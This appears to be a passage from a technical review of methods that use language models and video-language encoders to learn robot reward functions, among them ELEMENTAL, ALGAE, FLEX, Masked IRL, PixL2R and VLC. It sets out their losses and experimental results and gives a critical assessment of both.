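*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) argues that language models are good at identifying relevant quantities but bad at balancing them. In its method, a VLM writes only the features, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) then sets their weights in a linear reward. IRL looks for a reward that would explain demonstrated behaviour.

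The VLM receives the simulator code, a task description and images of a demonstration, and returns a feature function φ. The weights start out equal. The program trains a policy on the current reward and then moves the weights in the direction

(average total of φ in the demonstrations) − (average total of φ in the policy's attempts).

If forward speed is higher in the demonstrations than in the policy's attempts, the weight on speed rises. After five such updates, the VLM receives the feature values for the demonstrations and the attempts, and revises its function.

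In one case, the task was to make a humanoid run, and the first function contained forward speed, uprightness and heading. The trained robot was slower than the demonstration (0.40 against 0.57 on the speed feature) but slightly more upright (0.99 against 0.94). This update gives a feature a negative weight when the policy overshoots the demonstration on it, so uprightness got a weight of −0.107 even though the robot was not meant to lean. In the second round, the VLM rescaled the features and added sideways speed. The weight on uprightness rose to 0.253, and the average attempt lasted 932 of 1,000 steps, up from 691.

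Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine tasks in the IsaacGym simulator, using GPT-4o. ELEMENTAL scored higher than Eureka on eight of them, with an average improvement of 42.3%. That average counts one task as a 100% improvement because Eureka produced no program that ran; without that task, it is about 35%. ELEMENTAL also had five demonstrations per task from robots that were already trained, while Eureka used none. It took an average of 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for Eureka.

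A better test of generality uses altered versions of a task in which a four-legged robot runs forward, since GPT-4o's training data may have included the published reward for the standard version. When the robot had to run backward instead, Eureka's score fell from 6.88 to 5.62, while ELEMENTAL's rose from 8.49 to 9.30. Chen and colleagues suspect that memorized rewards partly explain Eureka's results on the standard task. But ELEMENTAL also receives a demonstration of running backward, which makes the new task much clearer than a sentence does.

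### Adding one missing feature at a time

ELEMENTAL's VLM rewrites the whole feature function in each round. ALGAE, the method of Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, keeps the existing features and looks for one that is missing. Suppose the robot in the spoon task starts with a single feature, distance to the spoon. The loop then runs as follows:

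1. The robot computes its best trajectory under the current reward, which goes straight over the pan.
2. GPT-4o receives this trajectory and a person's demonstration, which goes around the pan, as lists of states. It also receives a description of the scene. It names one feature that explains the difference, such as the gripper's distance to the pan.
3. A second query turns the name into code.
4. IRL refits all the weights to the demonstrations.
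5. The robot computes its best trajectory under the new reward. If this is close enough to the demonstration, the loop stops. Otherwise it starts again.

The researchers tested ALGAE in small grid worlds and on a simulated arm that carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. They scored the resulting trajectories on a scale where 1 is the best possible under the true reward and 0 the worst. In the grid worlds ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00. The arm was harder. These are its scores after the researchers moved the relevant object, with one column for each missing feature:

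| Method | Distance to laptop | Height above table | Cup upright | Distance to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Language model writes all features at once | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Language model writes features and weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reward learned from all 97 state variables | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random trajectory | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

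Learning from the raw state was hardly better than chance. The two methods that rely on the language model alone did better but tended to include many irrelevant features. ALGAE had a large advantage for the laptop but none for the person, and the results in the middle columns are uncertain because they come from three random seeds. In tests on Spot, a legged robot with an arm, ALGAE's lead over the language model's own rewards was larger than in simulation. In the cluttered room, the language model's rewards included the robot's position relative to every object.

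Step 5 is the weak point. Peng and colleagues decided when to stop the loop by measuring the difference between the two trajectories in the true features. Nobody has a list of the true features for a real robot, which is why the loop is needed. The researchers suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead.

Chen and colleagues also object to giving the language model demonstrations as lists of numbers. When they replaced the images in their own system with such lists, scores fell on all nine tasks.

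### Adding, generalizing and masking

ALGAE never removes or broadens a feature, so its mistakes accumulate. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduces FLEX, which can do both. FLEX also changes the source of the features, taking them from typed corrections and using demonstrations only to fit the weights. One demonstrated path can fit many feature sets. For example, a demonstrator who curves a cup around a laptop may be avoiding the laptop, keeping the cup near a bowl or just taking a curved path. The correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names the object and suggests the reason.

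After each correction, a language model performs three operations in a fixed order. ADD first checks whether the current features cover the correction. If they do not, the model names a new feature and writes its code. GENERALIZE extracts the intent behind the correction, such as protecting electronics, and broadens any feature that is too narrow for it. For example, distance to the laptop might become distance to all electronic devices. MASK checks each feature separately and drops those that are irrelevant to the task, running last so that it sees the features in their final form.

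The first experiment used a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent has to avoid hot appliances or dangerous terrain. Each of seven scenarios starts with a feature set that needs a different combination of edits. One competitor starts from a long list of features and masks the irrelevant ones, and another asks the language model for the whole new feature set in a single query. All of them used GPT-4o. The scores use the same scale from 0 to 1:

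| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Masking a long list | Single query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Generalize and mask | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's own three operations, so methods that have only one of them were bound to do worse. The single query is a fairer comparison because it could in principle make any edit. It scored erratically, with 0.64 on the simplest scenario and 0.99 on a harder one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model may need less guidance.

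In a separate test of 105 trials per operation, ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would cause at least one wrong edit.

The second experiment applied five corrections in a row to a simulated arm, with different objects on the table each time. In the coffee version, the user wants to protect electronics but starts with a mistaken comment, "Go near the bowl", which adds an irrelevant feature. The second correction adds a feature for distance to the laptop, and the third tells the robot to ignore the bowl. In the fourth stage, a phone lies against the laptop. The robot avoids both and the user is satisfied, although the robot has no feature for the phone. The error appears only in the fifth stage, when the laptop is gone and the arm carries coffee over the phone. The correction "Don't spill on my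 phone too" leads FLEX to generalize from laptops to electronics. Across three such tasks, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and leaving alone what was already right. Between FLEX and masking a long list of features, only the difference in understanding intent was significant. The researchers had fixed each preference in advance and showed participants the ideal trajectory, so the study tests how people word corrections, not whether they notice errors without seeing the ideal. In an offline test that combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, FLEX again scored high.

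FLEX assumes that a correction shows which features matter but not how much they matter. Given "stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores the part that should change the weight. Likewise, if distance to the stove is already a feature, comparative feedback such as "move farther from the stove" would change nothing, and only new demonstrations could raise that feature's weight.

### Telling the network what to ignore

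*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to compute the reward directly from the instruction and 19 state variables, such as the positions of the gripper, a laptop and a person. The language model only marks each variable as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0) to the instruction, and writes no feature functions.

The obvious way to use such a mask is to set irrelevant variables to zero. But if the mask wrongly removes the laptop's position, the network can no longer tell apart attempts that differ only in how close they come to the laptop. Hwang and colleagues instead keep all the variables and add a penalty during training. For each irrelevant variable j, the program adds random noise to that variable alone, which turns the state s into s⁽ʲ⁾, and penalizes the change in the score:

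total loss = IRL loss + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾, l) − r(s, l)|.

Suppose the instruction is "stay close to the person" and noise in the laptop's position changes the score from 0.6 to 0.9. The penalty is then 0.3λ, and training reduces the network's dependence on the laptop. If the demonstrations are strong evidence that the laptop matters, the IRL loss can outweigh the penalty.

In simulation, the same network without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach comparable performance. Setting variables to zero worked fairly well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. On a real robot arm, Hwang and colleagues measured how far the chosen trajectory fell short of the best available one. With the language model's masks, the average shortfall was 44.8% smaller than without masks.

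The masks depend heavily on the wording of the instruction. For clear instructions, the language model kept every variable that mattered, and about 79% of the variables it kept were relevant. For vague ones such as "Stay away", it kept 91% of the variables that mattered, and only 53% of those it kept were relevant. To clarify a vague instruction, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends away from the table, the user probably meant the table. This step recovered the intended meaning in 76.4% of cases. It raised the share of kept variables that were relevant from 53% to 71%, but the model still missed some variables that mattered, keeping 88% of them compared with 91% before. Missing variables are the more serious problem because they can hide what the user cares about, while an extra variable requires some more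 data.

### Correct code for the wrong feature

Zhang and colleagues also warn that a generated reward can be implemented precisely and still not match the intended behaviour. The methods check for this mismatch in different places, and each leaves something unchecked.

ELEMENTAL compares feature totals, so it can only detect differences that its features already measure. If the VLM had written average distance to the pan as the feature, the attempt that crosses the pan and the attempt that stays to the side would both come out at 22 centimetres, and the update could not distinguish them. ALGAE gives the language model the full trajectories, which do differ, so the model can find a quantity that is not yet on the list. ALGAE still depends on the language model to pick the right explanation, and Peng and colleagues say the method works only where the model's assumptions agree with what the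 user wants.

Text2Reward and FLEX rely on people watching the robot to notice behaviour that looks wrong. But behaviour can look right while the feature is wrong, as in the stage with the phone beside the laptop. The same could happen in the kitchen, where "avoid the stove" and "avoid the pan" produce the same path until someone moves the pan to the counter. Before deployment, a builder can rearrange the objects until the candidate features predict different behaviour. This is easier with generated code than with an embedding, because anyone who reads a function called "distance to stove" can guess which rearrangement would show whether it is the wrong feature.

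### What people still have to design and measure

These methods remove much of the work of writing a new feature for every task, but some of that work moves into the prompts. Hwang and colleagues tell the language model to use horizontal distance for bulky objects, which is the kind of hint that would have prevented the mistake with the pan. FLEX's prompts include sample code for computing a distance and for keeping a coffee cup upright, and specify where in the state vector to find the gripper's position. Someone has to write such a guide for each new robot or environment, though not for each instruction.

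The features depend more on measured state. Most of the experiments took object positions from a simulator. FLEX's simulated scenes also list properties for every object, and a function for "distance to electronics" finds the phone only because the phone's entry includes the word "electronic". On a real table, a recognition system would have to supply both the position and the property.

Cameras can supply positions in simple scenes. For their real arm, Xie and colleagues used an image-segmentation model and a depth camera to estimate where cubes were, and Peng and colleagues located objects for Spot in a similar way. Errors in these estimates cause errors in the features. If the camera places the pan 5 centimetres too close to the arm's path, the attempt that stayed 22 centimetres away appears to have stayed only 17 centimetres away. The function above then penalizes it by 0.03 at each of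 its 20 steps, or 0.6 in total, although its true distance warrants no penalty.

Other properties have no coordinates to estimate. An instruction like "stir until the sauce thickens" refers to a change that a camera may record but that doesn't appear in a list of object positions. The FLEX developers experimented with rigid objects and slow movements, and they expect that soft objects or fast tasks may need more than language to specify the features.

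## Training an encoder on video from one environment

A camera can record an event like a sauce thickening even if nobody has chosen a feature for it. The reward model then needs an encoder that reduces the frames to something it can compare with an instruction. In *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) kept the general scheme of LEARN, their model from the year before, but replaced its action counts with pixels. They also moved from Montezuma's Revenge to Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles everyday objects such as a faucet, a window or a coffee machine. The objects' positions vary, as in BabyAI, and the workshop version of *PixL2R* gives this as the reason for no longer relying on actions alone.

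### From three cameras to one score

Three simulated cameras film the arm, because from a single angle the arm can hide an object, or two different situations can look the same. The network processes the recording in five steps:

1. Each camera has its own convolutional network, a type of network that detects local patterns in images. It turns every frame into a vector.
2. The program joins the three vectors that belong to the same moment.
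3. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal memory, reads the joined vectors in order. Its output is the trajectory's embedding.
4. Another LSTM reads the words of the description and outputs an embedding for the sentence.
5. Two more layers take both embeddings and compute a relatedness score between −1 and 1.

Training adjusts all of these parts together. The trajectory's embedding does not depend on the description, so it has to retain everything a description might refer to.

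During training, the program keeps each frame with a probability of 0.1, which cuts the median video from 131 frames to about 13. This speeds up training and makes the network less sensitive to small variations in movement. When an agent learns from the score, the program keeps every tenth frame.

### A target for unfinished attempts

The model has to score an agent's attempt while the attempt is in progress, so Goyal and colleagues trained it on video prefixes. From a video of L frames, they picked a random length l between 1 and L and used only the first l frames.

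At first they trained the network to classify each prefix as related or unrelated to the description, as in LEARN. But an early prefix often doesn't reveal where the arm is going. In preliminary tests, a classifier trained on partial and complete videos made more errors on complete videos than one trained on complete videos alone. They therefore had the network predict a number,

s · l/L,

where s is 1 if the description fits the video and −1 if it doesn't. For the first 39 frames of a 130-frame video, the target is 0.3 with a fitting description and −0.3 with a wrong one. The loss is the squared difference from the target. Predicting −0.3 when the target is 0.3 costs 0.36, while the same mistake about the sign costs 4 on the full video and only 0.04 after 13 frames.

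This target is easier to learn from because early prefixes that nobody could judge contribute very little to the training signal. Suppose that after 13 frames the arm could still be heading for either of two objects, so that half of all such prefixes fit the description. A classifier can do no better than answer 50%, for a loss of 0.69, and the loss is the same for an ambiguous prefix of any length. With the numerical target, the best prediction is 0, for a loss of only 0.1² = 0.01.

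As in LEARN, the agent's language reward is potential-based, here with the predicted score as the potential.

### Negative examples that contain the named object

A network can learn to match videos with descriptions by checking whether the named object appears, without learning what the robot does to it. Whether it learns this shortcut depends on how the builder chooses the negative examples.

The dataset has 13 tasks but nine objects, because four of the objects have two tasks each, such as opening and closing the window. Suppose a video shows the robot pressing a button with a window in the background, and the program makes a negative example by picking a description at random from the other 12 tasks. Two of those descriptions involve the window, and the other ten name an object that isn't in the scene. If half of the examples are positive, a network that only checks whether the named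 object is present gets all of the positives and 10 of every 12 negatives right, for an accuracy of 92%. It would be useless as a reward, because the button is in view whether or not the robot touches it.

Goyal and colleagues instead paired such a video with a description of a task for another object in the same scene, in this example the window. Every description then names an object that is present, so checking for the object is no better than guessing. Scenes with a single object have no other object to describe, so for those they drew a description from any of the other 12 tasks, and checking for the object still works there.

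The rule also gives the network little training in telling opposite actions apart, a side effect they don't discuss. "Close the window" serves as a negative example for a video of a window opening only if the window is alone in the scene, and then only about one time in 12. The descriptions are also unreliable about direction. For a single door task, workers wrote both "Close the door" and "Open the door."

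Goyal and colleagues found that the network is somewhat sensitive to verbs. They measured how much a small change in each word's vector affects the loss, scaled so that the most influential word in a description scores 1. In "open the window", the verb scores 0.83. In "push the green button", it scores 0.53, compared with 1.00 for "green" and 0.94 for "button". They attribute the lower score to the button allowing only one action, so the verb adds little. These scores show that the verb influences the prediction, but not that the network identifies the direction of movement correctly.

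Larger datasets have the same problem. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey of learning from first-person video, warns that coarse or incorrect captions can lead models to associate a task with an object's identity rather than with the intended interaction.

### Sixteen scenarios in Meta-World

For each of the 13 tasks, Goyal and colleagues generated 100 scenarios with the objects in random positions. They trained a separate policy for every scenario, using Meta-World's hand-designed rewards, and recorded one video of the policy completing the task. Mechanical Turk workers wrote 520 descriptions, about 40 per task. The researchers set aside three scenarios and three descriptions per task for testing, which gave 39 test scenarios.

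Before testing the language reward, they trained 15 agents per scenario with a sparse reward, given only for success, and 15 with the hand-designed dense reward. Of the 39 scenarios, they kept only the 16 in which the dense reward led to significantly more successes. The others were presumably either easy enough for the sparse reward or too hard to learn in 500,000 steps even with the dense one. The results therefore describe scenarios in which more frequent rewards were already known to help. The same runs probably also served as the baselines. If so, the selection biases the comparison with sparse rewards in favour of language and the comparison with dense rewards against it, because it picks scenarios where the sparse runs happened to go badly and the dense runs happened to go well.

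Adding the language reward significantly improved learning with both the sparse reward (p = 0.007) and the dense reward (p = 0.034). The gain over the dense reward is more surprising, since experts had designed that reward for each task. Goyal and colleagues suggest that its parameters were not tuned well. They then changed one part of the model at a time, always adding the language reward to the dense one:

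| Reward | Mean successful episodes | p-value against dense reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward alone | 79.4 | – |
| Full model | 126.9 | 0.0340 |
| Last frame only | 133.5 | 0.0114 |
| Average of the word vectors | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| Average of the frame vectors | 78.4 | 0.9601 |
| One camera | 100.4 | 0.3789 |
| Classification loss | 102.0 | 0.6384 |

Each p-value compares one variant with the dense reward alone, so the table does not establish that three cameras are better than one or that the last frame is better than the full sequence. The test rescales the differences across the 16 scenarios and then ranks them, so an increase from 79.4 to 102.0 can be far from significant if it comes from a few scenarios.

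Each row also uses only one trained reward model, the one that did best on validation data out of eight hyperparameter settings (for one camera, eight settings for each viewpoint). The repeated runs vary the agent and the description but not the reward model, so some of the differences could come from chance in training the reward model. A strict correction for six comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the variant that averages the words would still be significant.

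According to Goyal and colleagues, that variant did well because the descriptions are simple. Knowing which words occur is usually enough to identify the task.

### Why the last frame was enough

A pressed button or an open window is visible in the final image, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that the last frame alone can show progress in these tasks. They argue that averaging fails because an unordered set of frames doesn't show which way the robot is moving. But a single frame doesn't show that either, so the missing direction can't be the whole explanation.

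Another likely cause, which they did not test, is that averaging gives the latest frame little weight. Suppose one component of the frame vector is 0 while the button is up and 1 once it is down. An attempt of 500 steps leaves 50 frames. If the arm presses the button at the very end, that component is 1 in the last frame but only 1/50 = 0.02 in the average. If the arm succeeds after 100 steps instead, the average is 0.1. The average therefore depends on how long the arm took as well as on whether the button is down, and the potential may hardly change when the arm succeeds. LEARN's action fractions have the same weakness.

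If dilution were the only problem, averaging over a short window of recent frames should work, but the closest evidence is mixed. *MineDojo* (2022) trained a reward model for the game Minecraft on YouTube videos and applied it to the agent's latest 16 frames. One version averaged the frame vectors, and the other combined them with attention, which can take their order into account. The agent succeeded at hunting cows 0% of the time with averaging and 83.5% with attention, and at milking them 6.5% and 64.5% of the time. Averaging did better at fighting zombies (72.3% against 47.3%) and finding a portal (89.8% against 37.4%). Order may have mattered less for finding a portal because the portal only has to be in view, but results for that task varied widely between the three training runs.

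If most training videos are of similar length, an LSTM that reads the full sequence can approximate l/L by counting frames, which it couldn't do from the last frame alone. An arm that hovered beside the right object without completing the task would then receive rising scores. Whether PixL2R learned this shortcut is unknown, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, found signs of it in a later reward model. When they gave their network the position of every frame, its scores rose more consistently in successful videos of unseen tasks (a rank correlation with time of 0.85, up from 0.79), but it became worse at putting failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in order (0.71, down from 0.82). They suspect that the network had learned to predict rising scores whatever the video showed.

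Goyal and colleagues caution that the last frame may not be enough in other environments. In the spoon task, the last frame shows the spoon in the gripper but not whether the arm crossed the pan on the way. Even if the model lowered the potential while the gripper was above the pan, the penalty would cancel out once the arm moved on.

### New layouts and new wordings

All the test scenarios come from the 13 training tasks and use the same robot, cameras and objects. Only the arrangement of the objects and the wording of the descriptions are new, so the experiment shows transfer to new layouts and wordings but gives no evidence about new tasks. Goyal and colleagues say the model can be reused as long as the objects and vocabulary closely match its training data. They leave new combinations of objects and actions to future work.

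The network learns its word vectors only from the training descriptions, which contain 248 different words. It cannot learn what "stir" means if no worker used the word.

### Starting from a pretrained encoder

*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) avoided this limit by starting from CLIP, an OpenAI model already trained to match images with captions from the internet. The paper's reward model, VLC, takes 12 frames spread across the video. CLIP's image encoder turns each frame into a vector, and its text encoder does the same for the caption. A transformer, a network built on attention, then processes the caption and frame vectors together, along with each frame's position in the sequence, and outputs a score for each moment. Training also adjusts the two CLIP encoders.

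Unlike PixL2R, a model that processes the caption and frames together doesn't have to compress the video into one vector before using the instruction, so it can pick out the details relevant to that instruction. Alakuijala and colleagues compared this design with one that first reduced the video to one vector and then measured its similarity to the caption's vector. Accuracy was 80.0% with joint processing and 60.0% with separate vectors.

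A model can do fairly well on the usual measures of matching videos to captions just by linking the objects in both. The test for this comparison is designed to exclude that shortcut. In each of 19 cases, a simulated arm starts from the same scene several times and grasps a different object each time. The named object is present in every video, and the model is right only if it gives the highest score to the attempt that grasps it.

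VLC's loss has two terms. The contrastive term takes a batch of videos and captions and rewards the model for scoring each caption higher with its own video than with the others, and each video higher with its own caption. With two videos, this is the same calculation as in the Bradley-Terry model. The ranking term uses the order of the frames. If S_t is the score after t frames, each video adds

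α Σₜ max(0, S_t − S_{t+1}),

so the model pays a penalty whenever the score falls during a successful video. For scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the only fall is 0.1. With the weight α = 33 that the researchers chose, the penalty is 3.3. The ranking term raised accuracy on the 19 cases from 80.0% to 88.4%, a difference of fewer than two cases.

The formula penalizes falling scores but doesn't require rising ones. A constant score of 0.9 has no penalty, and the contrastive term doesn't rule it out because it compares only complete videos. PixL2R's target fixes what the score should be at each point. Another remedy is the triplet loss that Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) tested in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*. It penalizes a constant score by requiring a later frame to score higher than an earlier one by a set margin.

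Roy and colleagues trained the same pretrained model on the same 132 Meta-World demonstrations with six losses, none of them VLC's, and tested the resulting models on three held-out tasks. The triplet loss was the simplest and did best on average, picking the better of two moments 68.9% of the time. The losses modelled on R3M and LIV, two earlier systems for learning from video, reached 66.4% and 52.1%. All these models score single frames, and their accuracy varied by task. With the triplet loss, VOC was 0.95 for pressing a button and 0.90 for opening a drawer, but only 0.07 for opening a door. No loss got above 0.14 on the door when the model averaged its scores over three cameras. PixL2R's good result with the last frame may therefore not extend to unfamiliar tasks with several stages.

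Alakuijala and colleagues also added failed attempts to the training data as further negative examples for the contrastive term. These attempts show the right objects without the right outcome. PixL2R had no such examples because all its videos show the robot completing some task. Failures are easy to produce in simulation, and Alakuijala's team made 1,600 by replacing an expert policy's actions with random ones 70% of the time.

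### Transfer to unseen tasks and other robots

VLC needs only video and captions, so it can learn from videos of robots whose actions are completely different from those of the robot it will later train. Alakuijala and colleagues tested it with three sets of training videos. For each set, they compared agents that received only a sparse reward with agents that also received VLC's score. The table gives success rates at the point in training where an agent with Meta-World's hand-designed reward has mastered the task.

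| Training videos for VLC | Tasks for the agent | Sparse reward only | With VLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 Meta-World tasks | 25 of these tasks | 58% | 78% |
| 40 Meta-World tasks | 6 held-out tasks | 41% | 72% |
| Real robots in many laboratories | 25 Meta-World tasks | 58% | 63% |

The agents received VLC's normalized score directly as a reward, not as a potential, so the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The researchers gave the sparse reward 50 times the weight so that success would outweigh the score.

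VLC's result on held-out tasks goes beyond anything in PixL2R, but the tasks were partly familiar. The researchers held out every fifth task in alphabetical order, and Meta-World's task names mostly begin with the object, so related tasks tend to fall on different sides of the split. For example, opening the faucet was a test task and closing it was a training task. Roy and colleagues prevented this kind of overlap by removing all variants of the button task from their training data. Four of the ten held-out tasks were dropped because agents couldn't learn them even with the hand-designed reward. On the remaining six, the best earlier reward model, LOReL, reached 59%. Both models' figures are uncertain by about 10 points, so VLC's lead over LOReL is less secure than its lead over the sparse reward.

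In a separate test, VLC had to pick the one successful attempt out of six. It was right 80% of the time on average across the held-out tasks, but accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 100% down to 20%, close to the 17% expected from guessing.

In a test of transfer between robots, VLC learned from 698,000 captioned episodes in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from real robots. Only 0.33% of the episodes show the type of arm that Meta-World simulates. Success in Meta-World rose by 5 points, a small gain given standard errors of 4 points on each figure. Almost all of the gain came from the 13 harder tasks, where success rose from 62% to 72%. On tasks that agents could solve with either reward, they learned about twice as fast with VLC. Some useful information carries over from real robots to a simulated one, but training on videos from the target environment added 20 points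 and took 2 hours instead of 256.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues later tested VLC with much less data, training it on five successful demonstrations for each of 20 Meta-World tasks. On successful videos of 17 unseen tasks, its scores still tended to rise with time (rank correlation 0.62). But when it ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, the correlation with the correct order was −0.18, slightly worse than guessing. A model that had learned that scores rise during a video, but not what failure looks like, would be expected to produce these results. The test doesn't show how VLC would have done if it had also been trained on the failure examples its developers recommend.

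To train their model, ReWiND, Zhang, Luo and colleagues create examples of failure by playing parts of successful videos backward, so that a robot grasping a cup appears to drop it. Trained on the same 100 demonstrations, ReWiND scored 0.76 on the ranking test. Adding Open X-Embodiment videos raised the score to 0.82, but removing the backward clips from that version lowered it to 0.56. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68% with ReWiND's rewards, and from 8% to 10% with VLC's.

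## Training an encoder on described differences between trajectories

PixL2R and VLC learn whether a video fits an instruction. Comparative feedback describes a change from one attempt to another, so Yang and colleagues trained their encoder on pairs of attempts. They aimed for an embedding space where adding a sentence's vector to an attempt's embedding gives the embedding of an attempt that differs in the way the sentence describes. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a method for choosing which attempt to show the user next.

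### Sentences as directions

Each training example is a triple (τ_A, τ_B, l), where τ_A and τ_B are trajectories and l is a sentence that describes how τ_B differs from τ_A. If τ_B is faster, the sentence can be "move faster", even if every user would prefer a slower robot. The triples only teach the model what the words mean. It later learns a particular user's preferences from that user's comments.

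A neural network turns each trajectory into an embedding φ, and T5, a pretrained language model, turns the sentence into a vector ψ. The alignment loss is

L_align = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The loss is low when the sentence vector points the same way as the step from A to B.

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions. The attempt that crosses the pan has embedding φ_A = (−0.4, 0.3) and the one that goes around it has φ_B = (0.4, 0.1), so the difference from A to B is (0.8, −0.2). Early in training, "move farther from the pan" might have the vector (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is then 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32, and the loss is 0.55. If training turns the vector to (1, 0), the dot product rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.37. "Move faster", at (0, 1), would have a loss of 0.80 on this pair, because B is slightly slower than A. In this example, the first dimension ends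 up representing distance from the pan and the second represents speed. Real embeddings have more dimensions, which need not correspond to concepts a person would recognize.

Training could also lower this loss just by making the vectors longer. Doubling all three would raise the dot product from 0.8 to 3.2 and cut the loss from 0.37 to 0.04 without improving any direction. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on length:

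α (max(‖φ_A‖ − 1, 0) + max(‖φ_B‖ − 1, 0)) + β (‖ψ‖ − 1)².

Trajectory embeddings can have any length up to 1 without penalty, while sentence vectors should have a length close to 1. As a result, "move slightly farther" and "move much farther" get vectors of about the same length, so the length doesn't show how large a change the user wants.

Training first updates only the trajectory encoder while T5 stays frozen, then updates both together. Accuracy is the share of test triples for which ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) is positive, so guessing would give 50%. The experiments used Robosuite, where a simulated arm picks up a cube next to a bottle, and Meta-World, where a simulated arm presses a button.

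| Training | Robosuite | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| T5 frozen throughout | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Both stages | 84.9% | 82.9% |

T5's original sentence vectors were evidently poorly suited to describing robot movements. The test sets are small, with 45 trajectories for Robosuite and 32 for Meta-World, so one badly placed embedding affects many triples. The measure is also lenient, because it checks whether the vector for a correct sentence points roughly the right way, but not whether it changes only the quantity the sentence mentions. If trajectories that stay farther from the pan also tend to be slower in the data, the vector for "farther from the pan" can point partly toward "slower" and still pass.

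### One vector for a whole attempt

The encoder processes each pair of state and action separately, much like the neural network in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), so something has to combine hundreds of vectors into one. The conference and journal papers define an embedding for each step and then one for the trajectory, without giving the formula that connects them. An earlier workshop paper does give it. Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, take the average,

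φ = (φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_{T−1}) / T.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes the 2024 features as a sum over steps. In the simulations, every attempt lasts 500 steps, so a sum and an average differ only by a constant factor. If attempts vary in length, a sum also depends on how long the robot took.

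Either way, the order of the steps is lost, except where a later image shows the result of an earlier event. But averaging embeddings is less crude than averaging distances, because the network can transform each step before the averaging. One component of the embedding could measure how far the gripper is inside a 20-centimetre margin around the pan, as the generated Python function did. The encoder can therefore separate the attempt that crosses the pan from the one that stays to the side, if the training sentences describe such differences.

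### From a comment to a preference

Once the space exists, the program can add the vector of a user's comment to the embedding of the attempt the user watched. For "move farther from the pan" after the attempt at (−0.4, 0.3), this gives (0.6, 0.3), the embedding of an imagined, improved attempt. Nobody has to find or perform a real trajectory with that embedding. The reward function is a second neural network that scores embeddings. The Bradley-Terry loss trains it to score the imagined attempt above the real one.

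The attempt itself affects this comparison only if the reward function is nonlinear. With a linear reward w · φ, the difference between the two scores is w · (φ + ψ) − w · φ = w · ψ, so the attempt cancels out. The comment would have the same effect whether the gripper had been 4 or 40 centimetres from the pan, and moving farther away would always increase the reward. A neural network can represent a reward that levels off, but it has to learn where from a handful of comments. Some imagined attempts also lie where no real ones do. For example, applying the same comment to the attempt at (0.4, 0.1) gives (1.4, 0.1), well outside the region to which the length penalty confines real trajectories.

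Yang and colleagues learn more from each comment by considering what else the user could have typed. Someone who asks for more distance, when they could have asked for more speed, probably thinks distance would improve this attempt more. The program samples k other sentences from a prepared list, adds each one's vector to the attempt's vector, and trains the reward function to score the attempt imagined from the real comment above all those imagined from the alternatives.

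Suppose earlier comments have produced a linear reward with weights of 0.2 on distance and 0.8 on speed, and the user now asks for more distance. The comparison with the real attempt can only raise the weight on distance. In the comparison with "move faster", the model gives the user's choice a probability of σ(0.2 − 0.8) = 0.35, so training raises the weight on distance and lowers the one on speed.

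This can be a mistake if the attempt was already fast, because a user who cares a great deal about speed may still comment on distance when speed has little room to improve. The simulated users in the experiments behave this way, because the probability that they mention a feature depends on its weight multiplied by the gap between the attempt and their ideal. Even so, in both simulated environments, the reward model learned better from the two kinds of comparison together than from either alone.

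The space can also be used without a reward function. The program searches a fixed set of recorded attempts for the one whose difference from the current attempt best matches the comment, then shows it to the user, who comments again. In simulation, this improved the attempts over 15 rounds but did not reach the best one. Each round uses only the latest comment, so the search can return to an earlier attempt. For example, "move farther from the pan" may lead to a slow attempt, after which "move faster" leads back to the first. Learning a reward avoids this problem because it uses all the comments.

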